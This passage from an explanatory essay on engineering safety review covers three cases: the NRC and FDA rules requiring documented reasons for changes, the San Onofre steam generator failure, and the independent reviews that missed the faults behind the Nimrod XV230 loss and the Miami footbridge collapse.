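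Restatements may also be rare in published findings because the NRC doesn't normally write up minor problems. The NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023) describes a plant that tested ten air-handling units but had no record of an airflow test for two of them. If control-room readings show that airflow was satisfactory, the gap in the records is minor. The licensee has to correct it, but inspectors would not usually put it in a report. In an earlier edition, the NRC also counted some failures to meet 50.59 as minor if the change had not been reasonably likely to need NRC approval. A restatement could therefore go unreported if the change itself was sound.

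### The FDA's guidance on changed medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also demands reasons from medical device manufacturers. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. When the manufacturer later changes the device, it has to decide whether the change requires a new 510(k). The regulation requires one if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use.

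FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) guides manufacturers through the decision with flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. An appendix warns that highlighting the flowcharts, or answering "yes" or "no" without further justification, "is not sufficient documentation". The documentation should allow an FDA investigator or other third party to understand the change and why the manufacturer decided it needs no new submission. This test is weaker than the nuclear one because a reader can understand a rationale without reaching the same conclusion.

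The FDA still lists this guidance as final, though it is not binding. A separate document covers software changes. In a cover note, the FDA says the guidance predates the quality management regulation that took effect in February 2026 and encourages manufacturers to review the new rule.

Vague thresholds have caused the same difficulty here as in nuclear regulation. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "significant" and "major" differently. Manufacturers can also misread "affect", because the agency counts improvements as well as harms. A manufacturer that redesigns a device to make it much safer will probably need a new 510(k). If it took "affect" to mean "harm", it could write "this change could not significantly affect safety" in good faith, and a reviewer could not detect the mistake from that sentence alone.

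The guidance also asks manufacturers to plan for a fresh assessment if their initial assumptions prove wrong. They must compare each changed device with the most recently cleared version, so that the comparison covers the combined effect of several small changes. (Under the NRC's draft formula for radiation doses, by contrast, each change starts from the result of the last one.) An engineer working out a cumulative effect needs to know what each earlier change did, and a file of answers that only restate the question would not include that information.

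One of the FDA's two model records concerns a tube that surgeons insert into blood vessels during heart operations. The supplier has stopped making the coated version of the tube's steel guidewire, and the manufacturer wants to use an uncoated one. According to the record, bare steel is not a new material for the patient, because the tips of the old wire were already uncoated and had passed biocompatibility testing. The record also cites an earlier product with an uncoated wire, a message from the supplier, and a memo confirming that no manufacturing residues remain on the steel. The record notes that removing the coating could change how the wire moves against the other parts, and refers to functional tests that found no unexpected problems.

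A reviewer could challenge this in detail. According to the record, the coating made the wire more slippery, so a reviewer might ask whether the tests measured friction. But for the flowchart question of whether clinical data are necessary, the model record contains only a ticked "no", without a reason. The FDA describes its examples as generalized, and the reason may seem obvious from the rest of the record. Still, the example shows that even a careful document can easily include an answer with no reason behind it.

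### Paperwork and boilerplate

Requiring reasons for every answer adds work. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, before the 1999 revision of 50.59, US plants spent substantial resources every year on long evaluations of insignificant changes. For medical devices, Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)*, a law firm's note for clients, calls the submission process potentially "costly, complicated, and time-consuming" and warns that wrongly skipping a submission can lead to recalls and prosecution. A manufacturer therefore has reasons to err in either direction, and a reviewer can't assume that a "no" was the cautious answer.

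A line or two is enough to justify a trivial change. The FDA accepts simple records for a new company name on a label, or for a supplier that changes a material's reference number but not the material. Its other model record is for a company that has bought a headache device and wants to put its own logo and contact details on the label. Much of the justification lists things the change does not alter, such as the warnings. The justification is adequate because only the logo, name, contact details and layout will change, and a reviewer can confirm that by comparing the two labels.

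A more serious objection is that people can learn to write paragraphs that look like explanations but give no more information than a restatement. For example, an engineer could write "Experienced engineers reviewed the pump against all applicable requirements and found its performance acceptable" about almost any pump. In terms of the earlier numbers, if originators can produce such a paragraph for 60% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Boilerplate may even do more harm than an obvious restatement, because a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept it. Language models make fluent text even easier to produce, which is one reason to welcome ONR's request that dutyholders disclose where they have used AI to draft a safety case.

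Requiring reasons therefore works only if reviewers look for facts that an originator would struggle to supply if the claim were false, and then check some of them. The manufacturer's test at 4.6 metres is such a fact, but it helps only if someone reads the test report.

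## The San Onofre steam generators: a change evaluation re-examined after the failure

Southern California Edison, which operated the San Onofre nuclear plant, fitted the plant's two working reactors with new steam generators between September 2009 and February 2011. One of the new generators leaked in January 2012, and neither reactor produced power again. Edison had used 50.59 to make the change without asking the NRC first, and its engineers had written down their reasons. After the leak, NRC inspectors and then the agency's Inspector General reviewed that record. Their work bears on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the record was complete, whether Edison was right that it needed no licence amendment, and whether the design was safe.

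### The replacement

A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin U-shaped tubes and boils separate water around them, producing steam that drives a turbine. The tube walls also keep radioactive reactor water out of the steam. Each San Onofre reactor had two steam generators. The originals were degrading, and in September 2004 Edison chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan to build new ones.

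The new generators were as tall as the old ones, but Mitsubishi changed much of the interior. NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the report of an Augmented Inspection Team sent after the leak, describes the changes. The new tubes were made of Alloy 690, which resists corrosion better than the old Alloy 600 but conducts heat less well. Mitsubishi therefore needed more tube surface and fitted 9,727 tubes in each generator instead of 9,350. It also removed a central support column. At the top, where the tubes bend, it replaced the old supports with V-shaped anti-vibration bars that rested on the tubes and were not connected to the surrounding casing.

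Replacing steam generators under 50.59 was normal. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), 53 of the 65 US plants with steam generators had done so since 1989, and six had first obtained a licence amendment.

### Edison's evaluation

Edison's engineers listed and screened the physical changes and the changes in calculation methods, and decided that three matters, all about methods, needed a full evaluation. The first seven of the evaluation's eight criteria cover physical changes, and the engineers answered "N/A" to each. They answered "no", with an explanation, to the eighth, which covers methods. The evaluation therefore did not address whether the redesigned tubes and supports were more likely to fail.

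The three matters were an earthquake analysis, the way engineers calculated accident stresses in worn tubes, and the use of a computer program called ABAQUS instead of ANSYS to analyse stresses. For the change of program, the engineers offered evidence that both programs came within 1% of the theoretical answer, and within 1% of each other, in sample problems. Edison treated the switch as a change to one element of its existing method, for which nearly identical results are enough. If it was instead a change to a different method, the rule required the NRC to have approved that method for the intended application, and Edison did not mention in the evaluation whether the NRC had done so.

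### The 2009 inspection

Three inspectors from the NRC's Region IV office reviewed the Unit 2 evaluation between 24 August and 4 September 2009, shortly before or as installation began. Unlike the plant's own review board, they were independent of Edison, but the evaluation was one of 35 items in their sample. The inspector mainly responsible for it told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that he spent two or three days on it. It was about his second 50.59 inspection, and he said he had gone into it right out of college. He remembered discussing the 1% figures with Edison's engineers, although nobody on the team was an expert in either program.

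The team reported no significant findings. The NRC relied partly on this inspection in its March 2010 report on the Unit 2 installation, so a few days of work by one fairly new inspector supported two official conclusions.

### The leak and the closure

On the afternoon of 31 January 2012, a radiation alarm alerted operators in the Unit 3 control room that reactor water was leaking through a steam generator tube. The leak rate was about 75 gallons a day, half the licensed limit, but it was rising, and the operators shut the reactor down within two and a half hours. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.0000452 millirem, against an annual limit of 100 millirem.

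NRC inspectors reported that more than 160 tubes in each of Unit 3's two generators had rubbed against their neighbours, and that some tubes that had not yet leaked had lost up to 99% of their wall thickness. Eight tubes failed pressure tests, and three of them leaked more than the limit for accidents at the pressure difference that a broken steam pipe would cause. Unit 2's generators had run for about twice as long, yet only two of their tubes had wear from rubbing against other tubes, about 14% of the way through the wall. Six other Unit 2 tubes had worn against retainer bars, which are part of the support structure, one of them through 90% of its wall.

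Edison plugged the damaged tubes, and many others as a precaution. Fairewinds (2012), in a critical report on the website of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, cites an Edison press release that put the total at 1,317, which would be about 3% of the tubes in the four generators.

Edison sought to restart Unit 2, but on 7 June 2013 it announced that both reactors would close permanently. It gave no reason in its letter to the NRC five days later. The agency then ended its restart review. The inspection report that records this decision also dealt with the last open questions about the cause of the wear (NRC, 2013).

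### Flow velocities that were too low

The tubes rubbed together because of fluid-elastic instability. When steam and water flow across a bank of tubes slowly, the tubes vibrate a little and the supports damp the motion. Above a critical velocity, the flow feeds energy into the vibration faster than damping removes it, and the movement grows rapidly. Designers express the margin as a stability ratio:

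stability ratio = flow velocity ÷ critical velocity

The ratio has to stay below 1. The critical velocity depends on the tube's mass, diameter and damping and on the density of the fluid. Mitsubishi calculated the flow with its own computer code, FIT-III, and used the results in a second code, FIVATS, to calculate the ratios. None exceeded 0.5, so the design seemed to have at least a twofold margin.

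After the leak, the NRC team built its own model using ATHOS, a code from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. Mitsubishi ran ATHOS too. For the one tube that all the compared analyses covered, the peak velocities were:

| Analysis | Peak velocity |
|---|---|
| Mitsubishi, FIT-III (used for the design) | 2.5 metres per second |
| NRC, ATHOS | 5.2 metres per second |
| Mitsubishi, ATHOS | 5.6 metres per second |

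If nothing else in the calculation changed, a ratio of 0.5 based on the first figure would become 1.04 with the second and 1.12 with the third. These ratios are only a rough guide, because density and damping would also change. Analyses by the engineering companies Westinghouse and AREVA gave velocities up to four times those from FIT-III. The design code had also underestimated how much of the mixture was steam.

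Conditions in the two units were nearly the same, so high velocity alone doesn't explain why Unit 3 fared so much worse. The inspectors thought Unit 3's anti-vibration bars probably held the tubes less firmly. Mitsubishi's preliminary explanation was that it had built the Unit 3 generators more precisely, so the parts varied less, fewer tubes pressed against the bars, and the tubes were freer to move.

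### Whether design verification could have caught the error

Appendix B allowed several forms of design check, and not all of them would have caught the error. An engineer who checked the vibration calculation using Mitsubishi's velocities would have obtained the same ratios as Mitsubishi. The NRC team found no problem with the validation of FIVATS; the error came from the code that supplied its inputs.

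Checking the validation documents for FIT-III might not have been enough either. Mitsubishi had one report that concluded the code was valid and another, from 2002, that concluded the results of both FIT-III and ATHOS agreed well with experiments at a French test facility. The inspectors had too little information to judge that comparison and were not convinced that Mitsubishi had tested FIT-III adequately. Mitsubishi also had not built a test model specific to San Onofre.

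A separate calculation of the San Onofre design with ATHOS would very probably have exposed the difference, because every later analysis with another code did. But it might not have led anyone to predict the failure, because the tubes moved in the plane of their bends, and designers had generally assumed that tubes were too stiff in that direction to become unstable. San Onofre was the first US plant where this kind of instability made tubes rub together. Still, velocities that differed by a factor of two or more would have been a strong reason to stop and investigate.

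Edison had some warning that Mitsubishi's design controls were weak. After an audit in November 2004 and a follow-up in March 2005, it imposed extra oversight on those controls and kept it in place until May 2006. But a supplier can follow its design procedures and still use a code that produces wrong results.

NRC staff disagreed about what Edison could have known. One branch chief told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that everything indicated Edison had not known about the code error and could not have predicted the failure. A former deputy administrator of Region IV said that Edison had known some velocity and stability figures looked wrong and had accepted them on engineering judgement. In December 2013, the NRC issued a violation for failure to verify that the Unit 3 flow and vibration design was adequate. It rated the finding White, the second-lowest of its four levels.

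### The completeness of the record

The Augmented Inspection Team concluded in its July 2012 report that Edison had appropriately reviewed the major design changes under 50.59, but left open whether it had properly handled two changes of method. In a follow-up report that November, also titled *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the inspectors closed this item, deciding that neither change needed a license amendment. They recorded one minor violation because Edison had not given a correct basis for its answer on ABAQUS.

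The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged the record more harshly in October 2014. Its staff compared Edison's screening with a chapter of the plant's safety analysis report and found at least 14 changed methods that the screening did not mention. An experienced NRC inspector who read the same chapter thought Edison should have screened at least 15 of the 41 computer codes listed there. The specialist who had reviewed the evaluation for the 2012 team said he missed them because he had checked that the changes in the evaluation appeared in the safety analysis report, but not that the changes in the report appeared in the evaluation. He also pointed out that an omission did not prove that Edison needed approval.

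The Inspector General also asked two NRC branch chiefs with expertise in 50.59 to read the document. They found broad, unsupported claims, including one that the new materials were "a vast improvement" in resistance to corrosion and wear. One said that if he had seen the document in 2009, he would have told Edison that its documentation was inadequate, possibly in time for it to be improved before installation. They also noted that an inspector would need far more time than the NRC allowed to obtain and read the supporting documents.

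By 2014 some of the gaps could no longer be filled. The NRC's reactor office told the Inspector General that it lacked the information to determine whether the screening should have included the 14 methods. It added that Edison might have legitimately screened out some of them without having to keep a record under 50.59.

### Whether Edison needed a licence amendment

The Inspector General interviewed 30 NRC employees and four current or former Edison employees. The NRC staff gave different answers on the amendment:

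| Reviewer | Was an amendment necessary? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The 2009 inspection team | No | Its review of the evaluation as part of a sample |
| Leader of the 2012 team | No, on what the team reviewed | The team did not look at everything and could have missed something |
| Region IV's deputy administrator in 2014 | No, on what the NRC inspected | A definite answer would take more inspection |
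| A former Region IV deputy administrator | Yes, in hindsight | Flow conditions and weak tube support made a malfunction more than minimally more likely |
| Branch chief who oversaw San Onofre | Yes, on present knowledge | Some answers would now be "yes", but neither Edison nor the NRC knew enough at the time |
| One of the two expert branch chiefs | Could not tell | The documents did not settle it |
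| Acting director of the reactor office | Could not tell | Edison might not have assessed every change |

Much of this disagreement is about which facts to use. The two positions are compatible because those who said "yes" relied on what everyone learned from the failure, while those who said "no" relied on the documents they had sampled.

The dispute about ABAQUS was different because the reviewers had largely the same facts but read the rule differently. The follow-up inspectors accepted the program because the NRC had approved it at other plants for "similar" applications, but the rule requires approval for the "intended" application. The engineer who wrote that part told the Inspector General that "tubes are tubes and metal is metal", but later conceded that his inspection plan was probably flawed. Region IV defended the decision by citing the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, where the NRC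 had licensed ABAQUS as a method for analysing pipe movements. Both expert branch chiefs thought the inspectors should not have closed the item. The acting director of the reactor office leaned towards Edison's original view that ABAQUS was only a changed element of the old method.

An inspector on the 2012 team explained that the safety analysis report had never described how engineers modelled the flow in the old generators. Because the report contained no such method for Edison to depart from, using FIT-III, the code that had failed, did not trigger the criterion on methods.

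The Inspector General concluded that there was no assurance that the 2009 inspectors had been right to accept Edison's "no", but did not find that they had been wrong. Region IV had left the wider question to the NRC board handling a petition from Friends of the Earth, which argued that Edison had needed an amendment.

It is also uncertain whether applying for an amendment would have saved the plant. A former head of Region IV thought that NRC reviewers would have questioned the design's acceptance limit of 95% steam by volume, because no other plant exceeded 90%. The acting director of the reactor office doubted that reviewers would have foreseen the wear. The region's deputy administrator thought they might simply have accepted the output of Mitsubishi's model.

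### The safety of the design

There was much less disagreement about the design itself. The NRC team concluded that the generators had too little margin to prevent the instability and that tubes could rupture if Edison ran them unchanged. The former head of Region IV called the generators "basically unlicensable".

Some senior NRC officials nevertheless said the leak had little safety significance. They were judging the event, in which the alarms worked, the operators shut the reactor down and almost no radioactivity escaped, not the risk from continued operation. An NRC analyst made a preliminary estimate that the worn tubes had raised the frequency of a large early release by about four in a million per year, assuming that a broken steam pipe would also have ruptured them. Edison expected a further calculation to show that the tubes would survive such a break if operators followed their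 emergency procedures.

A fuller 50.59 evaluation would probably not have revealed the design flaw. If Edison's engineers had answered the malfunction criterion in detail, they would presumably have cited Mitsubishi's stability ratios of 0.5 or less. Another knowledgeable reviewer could have followed that reasoning and reached the same wrong conclusion, unless they asked where the velocities came from and tested them with a different code. The missing reasons in Edison's record and the wrong velocities in Mitsubishi's analysis were separate failures that needed separate remedies. The NRC's review of its response to San Onofre reflected this, with topics that included both better assurance that plants comply with 50.59 and earlier identification of potential design problems. NRC (2015) announced 17 actions from that review.

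## The Nimrod aircraft and the Florida footbridge: independent reviews that did not redo the analysis

At San Onofre, a second flow calculation with a different computer code would probably have exposed the wrong velocities. But hiring an outside reviewer does not guarantee a second calculation. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) had an independent adviser on the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, and Florida required an independent peer review of a footbridge in Miami. Both reviewers approved the work, and people later died because of faults that a fuller review could have found.

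### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Haddon-Cave later told a nuclear industry conference that the design had carried this risk for decades, and that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not raised the alarm (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

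The MOD had a recent safety case for the aircraft. According to a passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems (the manufacturer) and the MOD's Nimrod project team produced it, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed.

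According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk around the hot pipe, was in both groups. The analysts had therefore listed the fatal hazard but had not properly assessed it.

According to a summary that Parallel Project Training reprints, BAE Systems did not disclose the open hazards at handover meetings in 2004, and the MOD's project team did not read the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave says the parties signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

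QinetiQ also gave its support. It could not have been certifying that the aircraft's hazards were under control, because BAE Systems had not finished showing this for two in five of them. At most, QinetiQ was certifying that the project had gone through its planned steps and produced its documents. A reviewer could have found the gap without a new calculation, by reading the list of hazards and asking what "Open" meant beside a possible fire.

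One reason nobody asked may be that everyone expected a reassuring answer. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and the review found that drawing up its safety case became a paperwork exercise. A reviewer who already believes an aircraft is safe will probably see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

### The recommendations after Nimrod

Haddon-Cave lists twelve common failings of military safety cases, several of which concern review. Auditors tended to check the process that produced a safety case rather than its substance. Authors argued that the equipment was safe without asking why it might not be. They also gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, which makes it harder for a reviewer to know where to look.

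Haddon-Cave points out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints years earlier. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave also cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who thinks that building a safety case and challenging one take different skills, and that projects often lack the skills for challenging.

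The review recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It called for one concise document covering the whole life of each aircraft type, supported by a single risk register. It also proposed the name "risk case", because "safety case" encourages authors to assume the aircraft is safe when they should be showing that it is.

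These recommendations are mostly about who writes the safety case. A short document by people who know the aircraft is easier to challenge than a long one by consultants who may never have seen it. But insiders who write briefly for each other can leave out reasoning that an outsider would need. ONR's 2026 reset of nuclear safety cases carries the same risk. To address this, Haddon-Cave says a safety case should show its workings on the outside, like the pipes of the Pompidou Centre in Paris.

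According to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009), the government's response included a new military aviation authority and changes to how the MOD managed airworthiness and dealt with industry. Not everyone adopted the new name. *MASSC Issue 3*, the MOD's manual on the subject, still calls the document an Air System Safety Case. However, the manual has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses Nimrod as an example, and a framework for assuring the quality of each case.

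### The joint that failed in Miami

The reviewer of the Miami footbridge built its own computer model of the bridge, but the model did not cover the part that failed.

The bridge was to connect Florida International University (FIU) with the other side of an eight-lane road. On 15 March 2018, five days after contractors moved the 174-foot main span into place, it fell onto the traffic below. One bridge worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten others were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

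The bridge was a concrete truss, with a deck at the bottom, a canopy at the top and a single row of diagonal members between them. Concrete trusses are extremely rare, and the failure of any member of this one would bring down the whole span. The collapse began where the northernmost diagonal, member 11, met the deck beside a vertical member.

A diagonal pushes on the deck at an angle. The downward part of the push presses the joint together, while the horizontal part tries to slide the diagonal off the end of the deck. Engineers call the sliding force the demand, and the joint's capacity to resist it has to be larger. The US bridge design code gives the capacity, up to a ceiling that depends on the concrete, as:

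capacity = 0.9 × [cohesion × contact area + friction factor × (steel area × steel yield stress + clamping force)]

FIGG Bridge Engineers, the designer, set the cohesion to zero and the friction factor to 1, so the joint's capacity depended only on the reinforcing steel that crosses it and the clamping force, which is the permanent force pressing its two surfaces together.

FIGG made one error in calculating the clamping force. Designers normally multiply a structure's own weight by 1.25 in case it is heavier than expected. That is cautious when the structure has to support the weight, but in this formula weight helps hold the joint together, so multiplying it by 1.25 makes the joint look stronger than it is. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which did calculations for the NTSB after the collapse, strongly recommends a factor of 0.9 here and considered 1.0 the highest that anyone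 could reasonably justify. FIGG used 1.25, which made the clamping force from the bridge's own weight 39% higher than 0.9 would have made it.

FIGG's other error was to underestimate the demand, which was nearly twice what it had calculated. FIGG had made four computer models of the bridge, and they disagreed. The model of the finished two-span bridge gave the largest sliding forces at the ends of the main span, but FIGG used two of the other models to design every joint in that span. The NTSB found that FIGG's models had produced reasonable estimates of the demand several times, but the designers did not use those estimates.

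FIGG therefore had evidence of the problem in its own files. If FIGG had reconciled its models in writing, as TxDOT requires for two separate analyses, it would have had to explain why it preferred the lower figures.

### The peer review

Florida's transportation department put the bridge in a category of unusual structures that needed an independent peer review. The department's manual required the reviewer to verify the design with different software and its own methods, rather than only check the designer's plans and calculations. This is the strongest of the three versions of reproducibility.

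FIGG at first planned to have another of its own offices do the review. In June 2016 the department told FIGG that it needed a separate firm. FIGG had not included this in its price, and it asked for bids. Louis Berger, an engineering company, bid $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean less effort. The next day it agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten.

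| What the review should have included | What happened |
|---|---|
| A model made with different software | Louis Berger built its own model of the finished bridge. |
| Analysis of the bridge during construction | Louis Berger did not analyse the separate stages. |
| Analysis of the joints, which was part of the original bid | Louis Berger calculated the forces in the members but did not check the joints. |
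| A firm that the state had approved for complex concrete bridges | The state had turned down Louis Berger's application in 2013. |
| Certification letters at 90% and 100% of the design | Louis Berger supplied only the letters for 100%. |

Leaving the joints out of the review probably mattered more than leaving out the construction stages. In FIGG's own work, the model of the finished bridge gave the highest demand at the joint that failed. If Louis Berger had applied the forces from its own model of the finished bridge to that joint, it might well have found the error without modelling any construction stage.

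The rules were clearer on one of the two omissions than on the other. The design code and Florida's guidelines both called for analysis of the construction stages. The manual asked for a comprehensive verification of the design but did not specifically require a reviewer to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the manual had required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at all the joints.

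### Fee, time and competence

Louis Berger's engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints at the start, but that FIGG had not agreed to the budget and time for it. He also said modelling the stages was outside the scope and would have taken much longer. The NTSB found no evidence that the two companies had reduced the scope in their contract, although they had cut the price by about 45% and the time by 30%.

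If the engineer's account is accurate, he knew what the review was missing, and limits on money and time weakened it more than lack of knowledge did. But he gave that account after six people had died, when it was in his firm's interest to blame the budget. The firm, Louis Berger, may also have lacked expertise. Florida required firms working on complex concrete bridges to have at least three licensed engineers with five years' experience designing them, and in 2013 the state found that Louis Berger's engineers had not shown enough experience. An engineer who had worked on more unusual trusses might have insisted on checking the joints or turned down the job at that price.

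Nobody noticed that Louis Berger lacked approval. Because of a technical error, the department's website listed the firm as approved, and Louis Berger cited the website when it told FIGG it was qualified. The department could have checked its own records, and FIGG could have asked for the approval letter. After the collapse, the department said the website was for information only and did not replace a company's own enquiries.

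Louis Berger had no role in the design, so it was independent in one sense. But FIGG chose the firm, negotiated its fee and set its deadline. A reviewer in that position has a reason to limit the work, and has to ask the company under review for more money if it needs to look further.

### The signed letters

Louis Berger's engineer signed and sealed letters for the foundations, the supporting structure and the span. In each letter, the engineer certified that independent review had verified the plans, that the designer had resolved all comments, and that the plans met state and federal requirements. The first letter is dated 13 September 2016, three days before the contract for the review.

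A reader could not tell from the letters that the review had left out the joints. The letters only restated the requirement as a claim that someone had met it. If Louis Berger had listed the joints and stages it analysed, with its calculated forces beside FIGG's, any engineer who looked for the joint at member 11 would have seen that it was missing. FIU was responsible for the project but had no professional engineers on its staff and relied on its contractors.

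The department carried out a quality assurance review of the peer review documents in November 2017, four months before the collapse. It asked for the technical proposal, the reviewer's comments, the replies to them and the signed letters, and FIGG sent these the same day. According to the NTSB's account, the request did not include Louis Berger's model or calculations, so an auditor could find all the requested papers in order without learning what the reviewer had analysed.

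### The cracks

Cracks in the bridge were a warning of the error. On 24 February 2018, a crack appeared at the joint with a loud noise when workers removed the temporary supports and the span first carried its own weight. The cracks grew much worse after 10 March, when contractors set the span on its piers and released the tension in steel rods inside member 11. They became more than 40 times wider than the 0.4 millimetres that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

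FIGG decided to tighten the rods again. Its responsible engineer reasoned that this would return the span to an earlier condition and so was not a design change, which would have needed independent peer review. Like the screening of a plant change under 50.59, this judgment determined whether anyone else would examine the work, and the engineer who made it was also the work's originator.

The NTSB rejected the reasoning. The span now rested on different supports, the cracks had grown and part of the joint had moved, so tightening the rods could not restore the earlier condition. Tightening them also made the sliding worse, because member 11 met the deck at about 32 degrees and the rods therefore added about 1.6 units of horizontal push for every unit of clamping force. The span fell while workers were tightening the rods.

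Bolton, Perez, the firm inspecting the construction, told investigators that peer review of the repair work before it was carried out had been requested at a meeting that morning. The firm learned at the same meeting that preparations for tightening the rods had already begun. All the organisations there knew about the cracks, and none closed the road. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought each had assumed the bridge was safe because the designer's engineer said so. If he is right, several supposedly separate checks all depended on one person's judgement.

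### Changes in Florida

In July 2019 Florida's governor signed a law requiring the state transportation department to review the design plans for any part of a transport project on, over or under the department's land, whoever pays for it. Had the law been in force earlier, the department would have had to review the footbridge's design itself, but only for compliance with its standards, which is a less thorough check than a second analysis.

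In October 2019 the NTSB recommended that the department's manual require peer reviewers of unusual bridges to check the calculations for the forces at every joint, and require a firm to submit its approval letter before it certifies anything. It also recommended that whoever is responsible for a bridge close it, and the road beneath, as soon as structural cracks appear during construction. ENR's *Final collapse report details Miami bridge teams failures* reports that FIGG and Louis Berger, which by then belonged to the engineering group WSP, declined to comment further on the findings.

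The recommendation on joints covers only the omission that proved fatal, so it would not help if a reviewer short of money left out something else. The UK and Germany have more general arrangements for checking structures, which also affect who the reviewer works for.

### Category 3 checks in the UK

Engineers who design a bridge for a British motorway or trunk road follow CG 300, the procedure set out in the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges' *Technical approval of highway structures*. Most other highway authorities use it too, according to Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures*, although each may have its own guidance on how and when to use it. CG 300 sorts structures into categories from 0 to 3, with more demanding checks for higher categories.

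For simple structures, the same person may lead both the design and the check. The template in Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate* allows the check team leader's signature to be omitted in that case, but only for Categories 0 and 1. For Category 3, which covers the most complex structures, the check team comes from a different organisation and makes its own calculations.

The certificate has separate places for signatures by the leader of the design team, the leader of the check team and a principal of the organisation responsible. A reader can therefore see whether a second person took responsibility for the check, but the signature alone does not show how much the checker recalculated. To judge that, the reader has to know the category and trust that the check team did the work required for that category.

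Florida's rules, like a category, fixed the kind of check before anyone discussed a fee, yet the reviewer still did less than they required. Protection comes mainly from comparing the checker's results with the designer's. If the checker has to produce a figure for each critical part and set it beside the designer's, an omission leaves a visible blank, whereas a signature alone can hide it.

### Germany's checking engineers

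Building law in Germany is mainly a matter for the states, many of which base their rules on a common text, the Bauministerkonferenz's *Muster-Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure und Prüfsachverständigen* (2012), which provides for the *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer. One state's version, Sachsen-Anhalt's *Verordnung über Prüfingenieure und Prüfsachverständige* (2014), was last changed in 2021 and was still in force in July 2026.

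Bavaria differs from Florida mainly in who the reviewer works for. Under Gesetze Bayern's *Prüfingenieure und Prüfsachverständige*, a section of Bavaria's ordinance, checking engineers work on behalf of the building authority, and the state's building ministry supervises them. Bavaria also has checking experts whom the client hires, but under the ordinance they are independent and not bound by the client's instructions.

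According to Gesetze Bayern, the ordinance also bars checking engineers from a job if they designed the project, prepared its structural calculations, managed the site or worked as a contractor on it, or if there is any other reason to doubt their impartiality. The ministry decides who may check structural stability. If part of a job turns out to belong to another specialism, the engineer has to tell whoever commissioned the check. A rule like that would have required Louis Berger's engineer to speak up if he had thought the joints were beyond his expertise, but not if the budget was the only obstacle.

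The checking fee also seems to be set differently. LBV Brandenburg's *Muster Prüfbericht Standsicherheit* (2024), a template for checking reports in another state, has an entry for the building's chargeable value, on which the fee depends. If the fee depends on the building's size, a designer can't lower it by collecting rival bids.

These rules are mostly about who the reviewer is. Checking engineers often make their own comparison calculations, but an engineer could satisfy every rule on independence and still only read the designer's work. Florida's manual was stricter about the analysis, since it expressly required different software and methods. Bavaria does, however, put the reviewer in a stronger position to do such an analysis.

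German engineers call the system the four-eyes principle. Hennecke (2021), in *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau*, argues that it makes construction safer. He is vice-president of the federal association of checking engineers, so his support is weak evidence of how many serious errors the checks catch.

### Errors that a second calculation can miss

A separate calculation of the Miami joint would very probably have exposed the error in the demand, because the two results would have differed by nearly a factor of two. The error in the capacity was easier to repeat, because the design code did not explicitly require the lower weight factor for this kind of joint. For that reason, the FHWA used 1.0 in its own check, although it recommends 0.9. A second engineer with the same habits as the first could have used 1.25 and obtained the same capacity.

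Shared inputs are a risk here too. Under CG 300, the designer and the approving authority agree on the basis of the design before detailed work begins, so a Category 3 checker can catch a wrong load in that basis only by questioning it.

There was hardly any calculation to repeat for the Nimrod. BAE Systems had not properly assessed the fire hazard, so a reviewer who recalculated only the finished parts of the safety case would have missed it. To redo the analysis, a reviewer would have had to start from the aircraft by opening the bay, checking how close the fuel was to the hot pipe, and asking the maintenance crews at Kinloss how often they found leaks.

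## How closely independent analysts agree when they assess the same plant

The errors at San Onofre and in Miami were large enough for a second calculation to reveal, because competent engineers' results would normally have differed by much less than a factor of two. In other kinds of safety analysis, competent people get very different results even when nobody has made an obvious mistake. Researchers have measured this disagreement in benchmark exercises, in which several teams analyse the same plant separately and compare their answers.

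### Seven teams and one ammonia store

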